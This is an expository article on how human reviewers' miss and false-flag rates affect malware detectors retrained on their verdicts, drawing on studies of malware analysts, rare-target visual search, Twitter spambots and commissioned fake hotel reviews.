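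The gold labels also served to test the detector, so the simulated reviewer's mistakes affected training but not measurement. The results avoid the distortions that arise when developers score a detector against the reviewer's own labels. A security company could not test this week's detector this way, because it would need next year's scans.

Another drawback is that malware the antivirus engines still missed after eight months counts as benign, both for the reviewer and in the test. A "perfect" reviewer is therefore one who always matches the engines' eventual verdicts, and m and f measure departures from those verdicts.

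### Detection with perfect and imperfect reviewers

All the figures in this table are for a detector false positive rate of 0.5%.

| Reviewer | Reviews a day | Malware detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 72% |
| Perfect | 10 | 77% |
| m = 0.10, f = 0.05 | 80 | 82% |
| Perfect | 80 | 89% |

Without reviews, the detector did about as well as the best antivirus engines on VirusTotal. The first few reviews helped most. Returns diminished at around 80 a day, where detection was already close to the 91% that Miller and colleagues got by training on gold labels for every file. Useful files were probably running low at that rate, since 80 reviews a day for 18 months comes to about 44,000, and the whole data set had about 68,000 files that no engine flagged on first sight.

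Perfect reviews improved the system by 17 points, but the gain fell to 10 when the reviewer missed 10% of malicious files and flagged 5% of benign ones. Miller and colleagues describe the design as robust to imperfect reviewers, and in absolute terms it is, but these fairly small error rates removed about 40% of the benefit. More reviews made up for some of the loss, as 80 imperfect reviews a day produced twice the gain of ten perfect ones.

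For the reviewer with m = 0.20 and f = 0.05, Miller and colleagues report that detection fell by only 5 points at a detector false positive rate of 1%. The better reviewer's loss was larger but was measured at a different false positive rate, so the two losses don't show which reviewer did more damage. At 1%, the detector had less to gain from reviews because it already caught 76% of malware without them. Both reviewers also had a false-flag rate of 0.05, so comparing either with the perfect reviewer mixes the effects of misses and false flags.

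The averages cover all malware, most of which is crude and caught by antivirus engines at once. Reviewers' misses should matter most for malicious files that no engine flagged when they first appeared. The data contained 6,873 such files, and with 80 error-free reviews a day the detector caught 44% of them at a 1% false positive rate. Miller and colleagues give no matching figure for an imperfect reviewer.

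### Why a miss usually costs little

The explanation that follows is an inference from the system's design. Miller and colleagues did not test it.

The reviewer sees only files that the engines failed to detect and that the detector scored too low for automatic relabelling. Without a review, these files would be labelled benign. If the reviewer misses a malicious file, it keeps that label, so the review is wasted but adds no new error to the training set. A false flag does add one, because it changes a correct benign label to malicious.

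The real share of malicious files in the review queue is unknown, so suppose that it is 20 of every 100. About 10% of the files that no engine flagged on first sight had a malicious gold label, and a queue of the most suspicious files should have a higher share. The table shows the number of wrong labels and the total training weight of the benign labels, where an ordinary benign label has a weight of one and a benign verdict from the reviewer has a weight of ten.

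| | No review | Perfect | m = 0.10, f = 0.05 | m = 0.20, f = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious files labelled benign | 20 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Benign files labelled malicious | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Weight of wrong benign labels | 20 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Weight of correct benign labels | 80 | 800 | 760 | 760 |

Even the reviewer who misses 20% of malware reduces the number of wrong labels from 20 to 8. Reviews reduce wrong labels as long as the malicious share of the queue is above f / (1 − m + f), which is about 6% for this reviewer. That is another advantage of sending the most suspicious files first. If only 2% of the files in the queue were malicious, reviewers with f = 0.05 would add more wrong labels than they removed.

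Miller and colleagues measured detection by moving the threshold until the false positive rate reached a chosen value. This also removes one kind of damage from unequal error rates, which would put a fixed threshold in the wrong place. Measured detection depended only on the order of the scores, and constant error rates largely preserve that order.

That last argument holds only loosely here, because the simulated reviewer's error rates are constant but those in the full training set vary widely. Malware that the engines detect gets the right label. Malware in the review queue gets the right label 80% or 90% of the time, and undetected malware with a low score always gets the wrong label because it never reaches a reviewer. This is instance-dependent noise, which the proofs for class-conditional noise do not cover.

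### When a miss is worse than no review

The table shows that reviews reduce the number of malicious files labelled benign but can increase the total weight of those wrong labels. Without reviews, the 20 malicious files contribute 20 units of wrong benign weight. A reviewer with m = 0.10 leaves only two of them labelled benign, but each now counts ten times, so the total is still 20. With m = 0.20, four files remain labelled benign and the total rises to 40. Under this design, reviews increase the weight of wrong benign labels whenever m is above 1/W, where W is the weight given to each of the reviewer's benign verdicts (10 here).

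The reviewer's malicious verdicts hardly offset this. Training weights errors on benign labels 33 times as heavily as errors on malicious ones, so the 16 malicious files that the reviewer catches together count about half as much as one ordinary benign label.

Reviews still raised detection by ten points at m = 0.10, and the most likely explanation is in the last row of the table. The reviewer's correct benign verdicts also count tenfold, and they lower the scores of harmless files that look suspicious, which are the files that use up the permitted false positives. Wrong labels make up 20% of the benign weight in the queue without reviews, but only 5% with the worst reviewer in the table. Testing several values of W and several miss rates would settle whether this explanation is right, but Miller and colleagues report only W = 10.

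But if the misses all fall on one kind of malware, the developers would be better off without the reviewer for that kind. Suppose the four missed files in the last column are copies of the same disguised program. Without reviews, they would carry four units of benign weight in total. After review they carry 40, with no malicious label to offset them, so training pushes the detector ten times as hard towards passing the next copy.

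The simulation almost never produced such a case. Each simulated verdict was an independent draw that depended only on the gold label. If ten near-identical malicious files entered the queue, a simulated reviewer with m = 0.20 would miss all ten about one time in ten million. A human expert who misses the first copy will probably miss the other nine. Near-copies are common because attackers constantly change their programs to escape detection. McAfee, an antivirus company, was receiving more than 300,000 files a day at the time.

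The experiment, which involved no human reviewers, shows that this system tolerates scattered mistakes. It has little bearing on the systematic mistakes that well-disguised malware would cause.

### Perfect analysts and uniform flips in 2026

Retraining on expert verdicts has since become routine in malware research. *Trident* (2026) describes it as the main response to *concept drift*, the gradual change in malware and benign software that makes old detectors unreliable. In this approach, generally called *active learning*, the system picks the samples whose labels would be most useful, experts label them, and developers retrain the detector. Most of the discussion is about how much work labelling takes. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) calls this the main obstacle, because each new sample needs either manual reverse-engineering or a slow sandbox run.

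*Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (Minnei, Manca and colleagues, 2026), the most systematic of the recent comparisons, assumes that the analyst is always right. It tested eight ways of choosing samples to label on 1.5 million Windows files and about 210,000 Android apps, with budgets between 1% and 10% of each new batch, and gave each chosen sample the label already in the data set.

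On the Windows files, at a false positive rate of 1%, a detector that was never retrained caught 57% of malware on average, and one retrained on labels for every file caught 87%. BADGE, a method that picks samples that are both informative and different from each other, reached 69% with labels for 1% of the files and 85% with labels for 10%. The choice of method mattered most when few files were labeled. With labels for 1% of the files, one method that picks samples spread widely across the data did slightly worse than no retraining, and Minnei and colleagues suggest that a few unrepresentative samples can disturb the detector.

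Poorly chosen samples were enough to cause that, even with correct labels. Wrong labels could presumably do the same, and a small budget leaves few other new labels to offset them. Several of the eight methods also pick the samples that are hardest for the detector to classify. If these are also hard for analysts, the analysts will miss a larger share of the malicious samples in the review queue than they would in a random selection.

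Minnei and colleagues tested one fallible reviewer, the detector itself, though they do not describe it that way. In *self-training*, the current detector labels the new samples it is most confident about, and those labels are used to train the next detector. Its mistakes therefore depend on the same features that the next detector will use. On the Windows files, self-training alone reduced detection from 57% to 52% when it labelled 10% of each batch, and to 48% when it labelled 80%. The study does not report the miss rate and false-flag rate of these labels, so they cannot be compared directly with Miller and colleagues' random errors. The drop in detection is still consistent with the expectation that mistakes tied to the features are more dangerous than random ones. A small amount of self-training became useful once experts had labelled 1% or 2% of the batch.

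Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues (2026) do include noise in their study of *SEED*, a method for updating malware detectors when few labels are available, although their main experiments assume labels that are limited in number "but reliable". They say a typical analyst can review about 80 samples a day, the number that Miller and colleagues had used as a setting for their simulated reviewer. The budgets in the *SEED* study are 50 to 250 samples a month, so the largest is about three days' work at that pace.

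In a separate test, they flipped between 10% and 80% of the labels, using one overall rate for malicious and benign samples combined. They scored each detector by the area under its precision-recall curve, averaged over the test months. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores about the share of malware in the data. The results below are for the setting with the fewest labels.

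| Data set | Share of malware | Score with 10% of labels flipped | Score with 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| BODMAS (Windows) | 43% | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| AndroZoo (Android) | 10% | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| APIGraph (Android) | 10% | 0.84 | 0.36 |

The same flip rate did much more damage where malware was rare. Part of the difference comes from the measure, since guessing scores about 0.43 on BODMAS and only 0.10 on the other two. The rest probably comes from how uniform flips affect an imbalanced pool. If the labelled samples have the same mix as the pool, 1,000 AndroZoo samples contain 100 malicious ones, and flipping 40% of the labels produces 40 misses and 360 false flags. Only 60 of the 420 malicious labels are then correct. On BODMAS, slightly more than half would still be correct.

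When malware is rare, then, flipping labels uniformly mostly tests the effect of false flags, which is the error that disguise does not cause. A reviewer who misses 40% of malware and flags 1% of benign samples would make 40 misses and 9 false flags on the same 1,000 samples. That is an overall error rate of 4.9%, less than half the lowest level that Amalapuram and colleagues tested. At the upper end of their range, where the flip rate is 50% or more, m + f is at least 1, so the flipped labels are useless or misleading.

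Amalapuram and colleagues also propose holding back doubtful samples and retraining on them once better labels are available. When noise-free labels arrived after one, three or eleven months, the AndroZoo score stayed close to 0.85 or above at nearly every flip rate in the same setting. These later labels were correct by design, but in practice waiting helps only with malware whose evasion stops working in the meantime.

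Research on active learning outside security makes similar simplifications. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) gives its simulated annotator a single error rate, α, the probability that the annotator's label differs from the true one. The running example's reviewer has α = 0.065, but so does a reviewer who misses 65% of malicious samples and never flags a benign one. In *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026) object that conventional active learning assumes infallible labellers, and that studies allowing for mistakes usually simulate the labellers with machine-learning models, which may err differently from people. They therefore compared eight common methods using labels from real crowd workers, but the workers labelled ordinary text that nobody had disguised.

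*More Is Never Less* (2026) tests malware detectors that are retrained every month. In one setting, the attacker modifies every malicious sample from January 2022 onwards, and the modified versions replace the originals in the pool from which samples are sent for labelling. The main measure is how much of the malware that the detector would have flagged each month evades it after modification. This resembles the situation in which reviewers miss many malicious samples, except that the attack targets the detector. An attacker who also fooled the reviewers would benefit further, because the disguised samples they missed would be labelled benign in the next month's training data.

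At least one recent detector is trained on verdicts from real investigations. *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (2025) describes a system for spotting reverse shells, connections that let an intruder type commands on a compromised machine. Its developers ran two versions side by side, one fixed and one retrained every day on the labels from past investigations. The retrained version found all 43 attacks that the fixed one found and ten more, with 77 fewer false positives. Real feedback clearly helped, but if investigators' verdicts were also used to decide what counted as a false positive, part of the improvement could come from the retrained version learning to repeat their misses.

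## Malware analysts tested on known samples

Miller and colleagues chose the error rates of their simulated reviewers. Two later experiments measured the error rates of real people, who judged programs that the researchers already knew to be malicious or benign. In both experiments, people flagged benign programs at a higher rate than they missed malicious ones, which is the opposite of the pattern in m = 0.20 and f = 0.05.

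In *Humans vs. Machines in Malware Classification* (2023), Aonzo, Han and colleagues ran an online game for 38 experts, most of them from security companies, and 72 novices, all students. Each player had an hour to classify the same 20 Windows programs, 11 malicious and 9 benign. The report on each program started blank, and players used points to reveal parts of it, such as the program's digital signature or its network traffic in a sandbox.

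In *I’m regretting that I hit run*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) gave 36 people a real Windows laptop with antivirus software switched off. A simulated chat window delivered programs that supposedly came from coworkers, and participants could run them, search the web and inspect the system before deciding. Twelve participants had little technical background, twelve had a computing background, and twelve had security training or experience. In each of two sessions, everyone judged three malicious and three benign programs. For the second session, the researchers added a simplified task manager that showed the files each process opened and the countries it connected to.

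| Reviewers | Malicious programs missed (m) | Benign programs flagged (f) |
|---|---|---|
| Game, experts | 1.7 of 11 (15%) | 2.3 of 9 (26%) |
| Game, novices | 2.8 of 11 (25%) | 3.9 of 9 (43%) |
| Laptop, first session | 13 of 108 (12%) | 41 of 108 (38%) |
| Laptop, second session | 6 of 108 (6%) | 37 of 108 (34%) |
| Laptop, security-trained group, first session | about 3 of 36 (8%) | 10 of 36 (28%) |

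The laptop users recognised 88% of the malware and 62% of the benign software in the first session, and 94% and 66% in the second. Lit and colleagues found a significant difference between the classes in both sessions when they pooled all participants. They do not report the security-trained group's results by class, so the last row is calculated from that group's overall accuracy and its results on individual programs. The security-trained group's overall accuracy was 82% in both sessions, so the new task manager did not visibly improve it.

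Aonzo and colleagues compared the number of false flags and misses per player, testing experts and novices separately, and found a significant difference only for novices. Because the game had two more malicious programs than benign ones, equal counts would mean a higher false-flag rate than miss rate, so the test understates the gap in rates. Even so, the evidence that experts flag too readily is weak.

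*You're better at spotting malware than you think*, a University of Waterloo press release about the laptop experiment, gives users' accuracy in identifying malware as 75%. That is the share of all programs, malicious and benign, that they judged correctly in the first session, so it doesn't show how often they missed malware or how often they flagged benign programs.

### Which programs people got wrong

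The percentages are based on very few programs. In the game, roughly 60% or more of the experts misjudged each of three programs out of 20. One was malicious, a virus that inserts itself into other files, so its report may have shown both harmless and harmful behaviour. The other two were benign. One belonged to the video game Fallout 4, and games often hide their code in the same ways as malware. The other was a keyboard-shortcut tool that the researchers had written, which intercepts keystrokes as password-stealing programs do.

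If each of the three programs fooled exactly 60% of the experts, the two benign ones account for 1.2 of the 2.3 false flags and the malicious one for 0.6 of the 1.7 misses. On the remaining 17 programs, the experts would have missed 11% of the malware and flagged 16% of the benign software. The three programs would therefore account for about half of the overall gap between the miss rate and the false-flag rate.

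The laptop experiment used obscure benign programs that behaved somewhat like malware. The researchers picked disk utilities because ransomware also reads and writes heavily, and file-sharing programs because remote-access trojans, which let an attacker control a machine, also open outside connections. But most of the malware was easy to notice. The ransomware encrypted the participant's files and changed the desktop background. The trojan's files were named after Windows system processes, but it opened no window, which made people suspicious.

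Only the third malicious program had a convincing disguise. It was a cryptominer, which secretly uses the computer to earn cryptocurrency. In one session it posed as a printer driver, with a licence agreement and a progress bar, and in the other as an Adobe updater. At least 12 of the 13 misses in the first session were on this program, so its miss rate was about one in three, while the rate for the other two was close to zero. Seven of the twelve people with little technical background missed it.

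The experiment partly supports the argument from disguise, even though it seems to contradict it. The overall m is low because two of the three malicious programs were barely disguised, and f is high because the researchers looked for benign programs that would seem suspicious.

Error rates in email tests also depend on which samples are chosen. *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026) describes a set of synthetic company emails that people sorted into phishing and legitimate. Each additional phishing-like feature multiplied the odds of a correct verdict by 0.68 for legitimate emails and by about 1.46 for phishing emails. *What makes phishing emails hard for humans to detect?* also reports that people did worst on the phishing emails that most resembled ordinary mail. An experimenter could get almost any combination of miss rate m and false-flag rate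 f by picking the right emails.

Aonzo and colleagues also checked that every report in the game contained enough evidence for a correct answer, and they left out malware that had not run properly in the sandbox. This made the game fair to the players, but it removed malware that stays idle when it detects a sandbox, which analysts are especially likely to label benign. They say real classification is much harder for this reason.

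The experts' habits with antivirus results may explain some of their false flags. The researchers showed these results for only four programs, and the results for two were misleading. Five engines had wrongly flagged a harmless disk-usage viewer, and 5 of the 28 experts who looked at those results called it malicious, as did 41 of 61 novices. The researchers reset the results for a disguised piece of spyware so that no engine detected it, but all 28 experts who looked still recognised it. Aonzo and colleagues suggest that analysts are used to engines missing new malware, so they don't treat a lack of detections as proof that a program is safe, but they tend to believe a detection. Calling a program benign also takes more work, because the analyst has to rule out every sign of harm.

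The game's results give some reason to hope that a detector would not copy all of these mistakes. The researchers trained two machine-learning classifiers on about 22,000 other programs and tested them in the game. The classifiers were about as accurate as the experts but mostly failed on different programs. The experts relied more on what a program did when it ran, while the classifiers relied more on properties of the file, and those properties may not reveal what misled the experts. But the classifiers were trained on labels based largely on antivirus results, and nobody has tested them after training on the players' verdicts.

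### Ability and readiness to flag

In both experiments, about half of the programs were malicious, and participants knew their task was to find malware. Lit and colleagues acknowledge that this primed people to answer "malicious". *Signal detection theory* offers a way to estimate how much that matters, because it measures how well a person can distinguish two classes separately from how ready they are to report one of them.

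In its simplest form, every sample arouses some amount of suspicion in the reviewer. For benign samples the amounts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. For malicious samples they follow a curve of the same width around a higher average. The reviewer flags any sample whose suspicion is above a threshold. Two numbers describe the reviewer, as Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, explain:

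- d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the two averages. Psychologists call it sensitivity, but it is not the sensitivity 1 − m used elsewhere for reviewers.
- c, the criterion, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages. A positive c means that the reviewer is reluctant to flag, and a negative c means that the reviewer flags readily.

Write z(p) for the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area below it, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.8) = 0.84. Then

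d′ = z(1 − m) − z(f)

c = −[z(1 − m) + z(f)] / 2.

In this model, m is greater than f exactly when c is positive. The formulas give the following rough values when each group of people is treated as a single reviewer.

| Reviewer | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| Game, experts | 1.7 | −0.2 |
| Laptop, first session | 1.5 | −0.4 |
| Laptop, second session | 2.0 | −0.6 |
| Running example (m = 0.20, f = 0.05) | 2.5 | +0.4 |

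A reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should flag a sample when it is more likely to be malicious than benign. With base rate b, this puts the criterion at

c = ln[(1 − b) / b] / d′.

In the game, where 11 of 20 programs were malicious, the best criterion for the experts was −0.12. Their actual criterion was −0.18, so they flagged programs about as readily as they should have for that mix.

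If the same experts reviewed a queue in which 10% of the samples were malicious, their d′ would still be 1.7, but the best criterion would rise to 1.31. At that criterion, they would miss 68% of the malware but flag only 1.6% of the benign samples. They would make about 83 mistakes per 1,000 samples, compared with about 245 if they kept flagging as they did in the game.

Few analysts would go that far, because a missed intrusion usually does more harm than a false alarm. If they considered a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion at this base rate would be 0, and both error rates would be 20%. Analysts with the same skill can therefore produce more false flags than misses, equal rates of both, or many more misses.

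For this reason, developers should not use error rates from a half-malicious test to correct labels from a live queue. With the experts' rates from the game, the corrected cut would be 0.55, compared with 0.425 for the running example's reviewer.

Disguise makes malicious samples arouse less suspicion, so more of them fall below the reviewer's threshold for flagging even if that threshold hasn't changed. The miss rate, m, rises while the false-positive rate, f, stays the same. Because c is calculated from m, it rises too, so a positive c does not prove that a reviewer is cautious. Changes in f over time are better evidence. If reviewers are becoming more reluctant to flag, f falls as m rises, whereas a rise in m alone is more likely to come from better disguise.

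### When targets are rare

Visual search experiments show that people are less ready to report a target when targets are rare. In the best-known experiment, by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), participants searched images somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Fleck and Mitroff found a similar result in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), where people searched for tools among pictures of other objects. People missed 10% of the tools when 50% of the images contained one, 19% when 10% did, and 31% when 2% did. False alarms fell from 0.7% to 0.06%.

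Caruso and colleagues combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion moved strongly towards "no target" (standardised effect 1.8), while d′ showed no reliable change. The shift grew with the difference in target frequency and was as large in professionals as in novices. The true effect may be somewhat smaller, since small studies reported the largest shifts, which can be a sign of publication bias.

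The closest tests on a security task are of airport baggage screeners. *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, in Scientific American, describes an experiment in which screeners examined five sets of X-rayed bags, with weapons rare in every set except the fourth. The screeners found weapons more reliably in the fourth set, and some of the improvement lasted into the fifth. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of this research, reports that people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare. The malware equivalent would be an analyst who closes a report after reading two parts of it instead of five.

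The rarity of each kind of target also affects how often people miss it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on data from a mobile game in which players look for 78 kinds of illegal item in luggage. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may have been harder to recognise. Still, the gap suggests that an analyst who sees common malware every day could often miss a kind that almost never turns up.

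One reason to expect a smaller effect in malware analysis is that an analyst who spends minutes on a program has time to reconsider. The people in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment took less than three seconds per image on average, and some of their misses were slips in which they saw the target but pressed the wrong key. When another group of ten people could correct their previous answer, the miss rates were 4%, 10% and 10%, and rarity had no significant effect.

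The other reason is feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments where people learned after every answer whether they were right. In some experiments where people classified one item at a time without feedback, rarity had the opposite effect: people widened their idea of the rare category to include more borderline cases. Malware review is also a classification task, and an analyst who passes a malicious file may not find out for months, if ever.

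Feedback seems to matter mainly because it teaches people how rare the targets are. Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback and still found many more misses when targets were rare, probably because they told participants about the rarity in advance. Analysts also know that targets are rare in their own queue. On balance, a live queue should have a higher m and a lower f than the two malware experiments did, though these studies don't show by how much. Neither malware experiment varied the base rate.

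### Planting known samples

A team can measure its reviewers' errors by planting samples of known class in the ordinary queue and recording the verdicts. Airports already do this with threats, using a system called Threat Image Projection. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system adds a fictitious gun or explosive to the X-ray of a real bag. A screener who spots it learns immediately that it was a test, and screeners with poor monthly scores have to retrain. The planted images measure only misses, so a team that wants to compare misses with false alarms needs to plant benign samples as well.

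Planting known samples can change the miss rate it is supposed to measure. Becker and colleagues had people look for a letter T that appeared in 10% of 250 displays, and added 50 displays that all contained a T and were followed by feedback. People then found more of the targets in the original 250. Later experiments in the same study traced the improvement to targets seeming more common. The improvement was largely limited to targets that resembled the planted ones. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. However, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier work in which bursts of frequent targets with feedback also raised false alarms. A team that plants a lot of malware could therefore measure a miss rate m that is too low and a false alarm rate f that is too high.

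The following design avoids most of these problems.

1. Draw the malicious samples from past submissions to the same queue, and include some that reviewers or antivirus engines did not recognise at first. Even then, every known malicious sample is one that somebody eventually caught, so the true m is probably higher than the measured one.
2. Draw the benign samples from the same queue at random, after careful checking, instead of choosing those that look suspicious.
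3. Remove anything that gives the answer away. If a web search for the file's fingerprint brings up an old malware report, the test measures whether reviewers search the web. Aonzo and colleagues anonymised their reports to prevent this.
4. Plant both classes at the queue's usual base rate. At 10%, this means nine benign samples for every malicious one. Planting 100 malicious samples alone among 10,000 ordinary ones would roughly double the share of malware in a queue where it is normally 1%.
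5. Don't tell reviewers which samples are planted, and hold back the results until the test is over.

The fourth point requires the most reviewing, because a test with equal numbers of malicious and benign samples would give more information per verdict. With an equal split, however, reviewers would soon notice that malware had become common.

### How many samples a test needs

Suppose a team plants 100 malicious and 900 benign samples, and the reviewer misses 20 of the malicious ones and flags 45 of the benign ones. The estimated miss rate is m = 0.20 and the estimated false-flag rate is f = 0.05, as in the running example. The 95% confidence intervals are 13% to 29% for m and 4% to 7% for f. Intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests.

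To test for asymmetry, the team should look at the difference between the two rates. With n malicious and k × n benign samples, its standard error is

√[m(1 − m) / n + f(1 − f) / (k × n)].

The standard error of the difference here is 0.041. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 7 to 23 percentage points. It excludes zero, so the team can conclude that this reviewer misses a larger share of malicious samples than he or she flags of benign ones. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the 100 malicious samples, so adding more benign ones would barely narrow the interval.

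The same reasoning gives the size of test needed. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of malicious samples is about

n = 7.85 × [m(1 − m) + f(1 − f) / k] / (m − f)².

| True rates | Equal numbers of each class | Nine benign per malicious |
|---|---|---|
| m = 0.20, f = 0.05 | 73 malicious, 73 benign | 58 malicious, 522 benign |
| m = 0.10, f = 0.05 | 432 malicious, 432 benign | 300 malicious, 2,700 benign |
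| m = 0.15, f = 0.26 | 208 malicious, 208 benign | 97 malicious, 873 benign |

At 80 reviews a day, one analyst needs a little over seven days to review the 580 samples in the first row and more than seven weeks to review the 3,000 in the second. A team can spread the planted samples over several months, but detecting a small asymmetry still takes a lot of analyst time.

These numbers assume that the verdicts are independent, which requires different programs. If the 100 malicious samples were ten programs with ten near-identical copies each, and the reviewer missed every copy of two programs, the count would still be 20 misses in 100. But the evidence would amount to two misses in ten, and the interval for m would widen to between 6% and 51%. The malware experiments have the same weakness. The 38 experts in the game gave 418 verdicts on malicious programs, but on only 11 programs, and the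 laptop users' 108 verdicts in each session covered only three. Adding participants would have improved the estimates of how people perform on those particular programs, but hardly improved the estimates for malware in general.

An average m is also a poor guide to how often the reviewer misses disguised malware. If 20 of the 100 planted samples are well disguised and the reviewer misses 12 of them, along with 8 of the 80 plain ones, the overall miss rate is 20%, but the rate for disguised samples is 60%, with an interval from 39% to 78%. That interval includes 50%, above which a detector with the standard cut can learn to pass such malware. To find out whether the reviewer's rate for disguised samples is above 50%, the team can plant more of them and fewer plain ones, keeping the total the same. It then has to weight the two groups by their real shares when it calculates the average m.

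## Fake accounts and fake reviews

People who judge social media accounts and online reviews mostly miss fakes at a higher rate than they flag genuine ones, whereas people in the malware experiments flagged benign programs at a higher rate than they missed malicious ones. Two studies measured both error rates on samples whose class the researchers already knew, and in both, reviewers accepted most of the convincing fakes as genuine.

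### Older and newer spambots

*The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2017) tested whether Twitter users could recognise spambots, automated accounts that promote something while posing as people. The older spambots repeatedly posted job offers. The newer ones, which the researchers call social spambots, came from three campaigns. One group retweeted every post by a candidate for mayor of Rome within minutes, another promoted a phone app, and the third advertised products on Amazon. The political accounts had stolen photos, invented biographies and thousands of followers, and they posted quotations, songs and videos between retweets. Dozens of real users tried to start conversations with them.

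The reviewers were 247 crowd workers from 42 countries. Each account received three verdicts, and the majority decided. Some accounts disappeared during the test, which left 4,286.

| Accounts | Number | Error rate of the majority verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 1,377 | f = 8% |
| Older spambots | 1,516 | m = 9% |
| Newer spambots, all three campaigns | 1,393 | m = 76% |
| Amazon campaign | about 400 | m = 49% |
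| Phone app campaign | about 500 | m = 83% |
| Political campaign | about 500 | m = 92% |

(Cresci and colleagues do not give the app campaign's rate or the size of each campaign. Those figures follow from their other results.)

The change of adversary raised m from 9% to 76% and left f unchanged. In one sense f could not have changed, because every comparison used the same genuine accounts. But the genuine accounts in a reviewer's mixed queue also stay the same when the adversary changes, and the result fits the signal detection model, in which better disguise raises only m. Over several years f might well change too, for instance if reviewers heard about the political campaign and began to suspect anyone who retweets a lot.

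Pooling the old and new spambots gives m = 41%, which describes neither kind. If older spambots made up 90% of the fakes, the same crowd would have an m of about 15%, and if they made up 10%, about 70%. A miss rate measured last year can therefore be badly out of date even though the reviewers are as good as they were. ("Older" and "newer" refer to design more than to date. The Amazon spambots were created in 2011 on average, and one of the two groups of job spammers in 2013.)

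The political campaign is the extreme case, because the crowd flagged 8% of its accounts and 8% of the genuine ones. That makes m + f almost exactly 1 for this group, so the verdicts do not help distinguish its accounts from genuine ones. A detector trained on those verdicts would learn to score these spambots like genuine accounts, much as in the earlier example of disguised malware.

Twitter's suspension rates varied even more. By the time Cresci and colleagues checked, Twitter had suspended 0.2% of the genuine accounts, 99% of a group that posted scam links, and 73% of a batch of fake followers. It had suspended fewer than 5% of the accounts in each of the newer campaigns, and none in the Amazon one. A developer who used suspension as the malicious label would get an f of 0.2% and an m between 1% and 100%, depending on the group. Disguise does not explain all the misses, because Twitter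 had also not suspended 91% of an older group of spambots that academic detectors could already recognise.

To qualify, workers had to answer more than 70% of the hidden test questions correctly. The spambots in those questions were all older, easily recognised ones. The screening probably made the crowd look a little better at spotting old spambots than unscreened workers would have, and it did not select for people who could spot new ones. Any team that screens its reviewers with well-known past samples runs the same risk.

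### How far to trust the account labels

Measuring m requires knowing which accounts were spambots. To identify them, Cresci and colleagues compared the suspicious accounts with one another and looked for shared behaviour. They certified as spambots half of the candidate's retweeters, 94% of the accounts that promoted the app, and 89% of those that posted the suspicious Amazon links. The crowd workers judged accounts one at a time, so they had little chance of noticing that hundreds of accounts had retweeted the same post within minutes.

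If some of the certified spambots were really enthusiastic human supporters, the crowd was right to call them genuine. But wrong labels cannot plausibly explain the whole result, because about 80% of the accounts labelled as new spambots would have to be people for the crowd to have been as good at spotting new spambots as old ones. For the political group alone, we cannot tell from the crowd's verdicts whether the accounts were perfectly disguised spambots or mislabelled people. The crowd would flag 8% of them either way, so the case for calling them spambots depends on their coordination.

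Cresci and colleagues describe the genuine accounts in this collection as a random sample of users who had replied to a simple question. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, found that checking whether an account had tweeted the word "earthquake" separated the humans from the bots with 98% accuracy. The genuine accounts came from an earlier project on natural disasters, in which an automated account replied to people who mentioned earthquakes and asked them for details.

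The crowd workers did not know about this shortcut, so it should not have affected m. But the f of 8% was measured on people who tweet about earthquakes and answer strangers' questions, and other users might look more or less suspicious. The shortcut is a bigger problem for a detector trained on the collection, which can classify nearly every account correctly by recognizing tweets about earthquakes.

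Most of the other public collections of Twitter bots have similar flaws. In one of them, checking only whether an account was verified worked almost as well as the best published detector, probably because the people who built the collection had automatically labelled verified accounts human. Hays and colleagues also trained detectors on nine of ten collections at a time and tested them on the tenth. In seven of the ten tests, the average of the detection rates for bots and humans was between 52% and 62%, where guessing gives 50%. Two of the three exceptions shared data with the training collections.

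### Hotel reviews written to order

In *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011) commissioned fake reviews so that they didn't have to recognise existing ones. Through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, they paid 400 people a dollar each to review one of 20 popular Chicago hotels. They asked the writers to imagine that they worked in the hotel's marketing department and that their boss wanted a realistic, positive review written as if by a guest.

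Ott and colleagues drew the truthful class from all 6,977 TripAdvisor reviews of the same hotels. They kept only five-star reviews in English of at least 150 characters, and dropped those by first-time reviewers because these seemed more likely to be fake. They then chose 400 of the remaining 2,124, with lengths similar to those of the commissioned reviews.

The researchers first tried to recruit judges on Mechanical Turk, but some of the workers seemed to answer at random. Three student volunteers then judged 160 of the reviews, half of them fake.

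| Reviewer | Fakes missed (m) | Truthful reviews flagged (f) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 64% | 13% | 62% |
| Judge 2 | 81% | 5% | 57% |
| Judge 3 | 64% | 30% | 53% |
| Majority of the three | 76% | 8% | 58% |
| Fake if any judge flags it | 39% | 40% | 61% |
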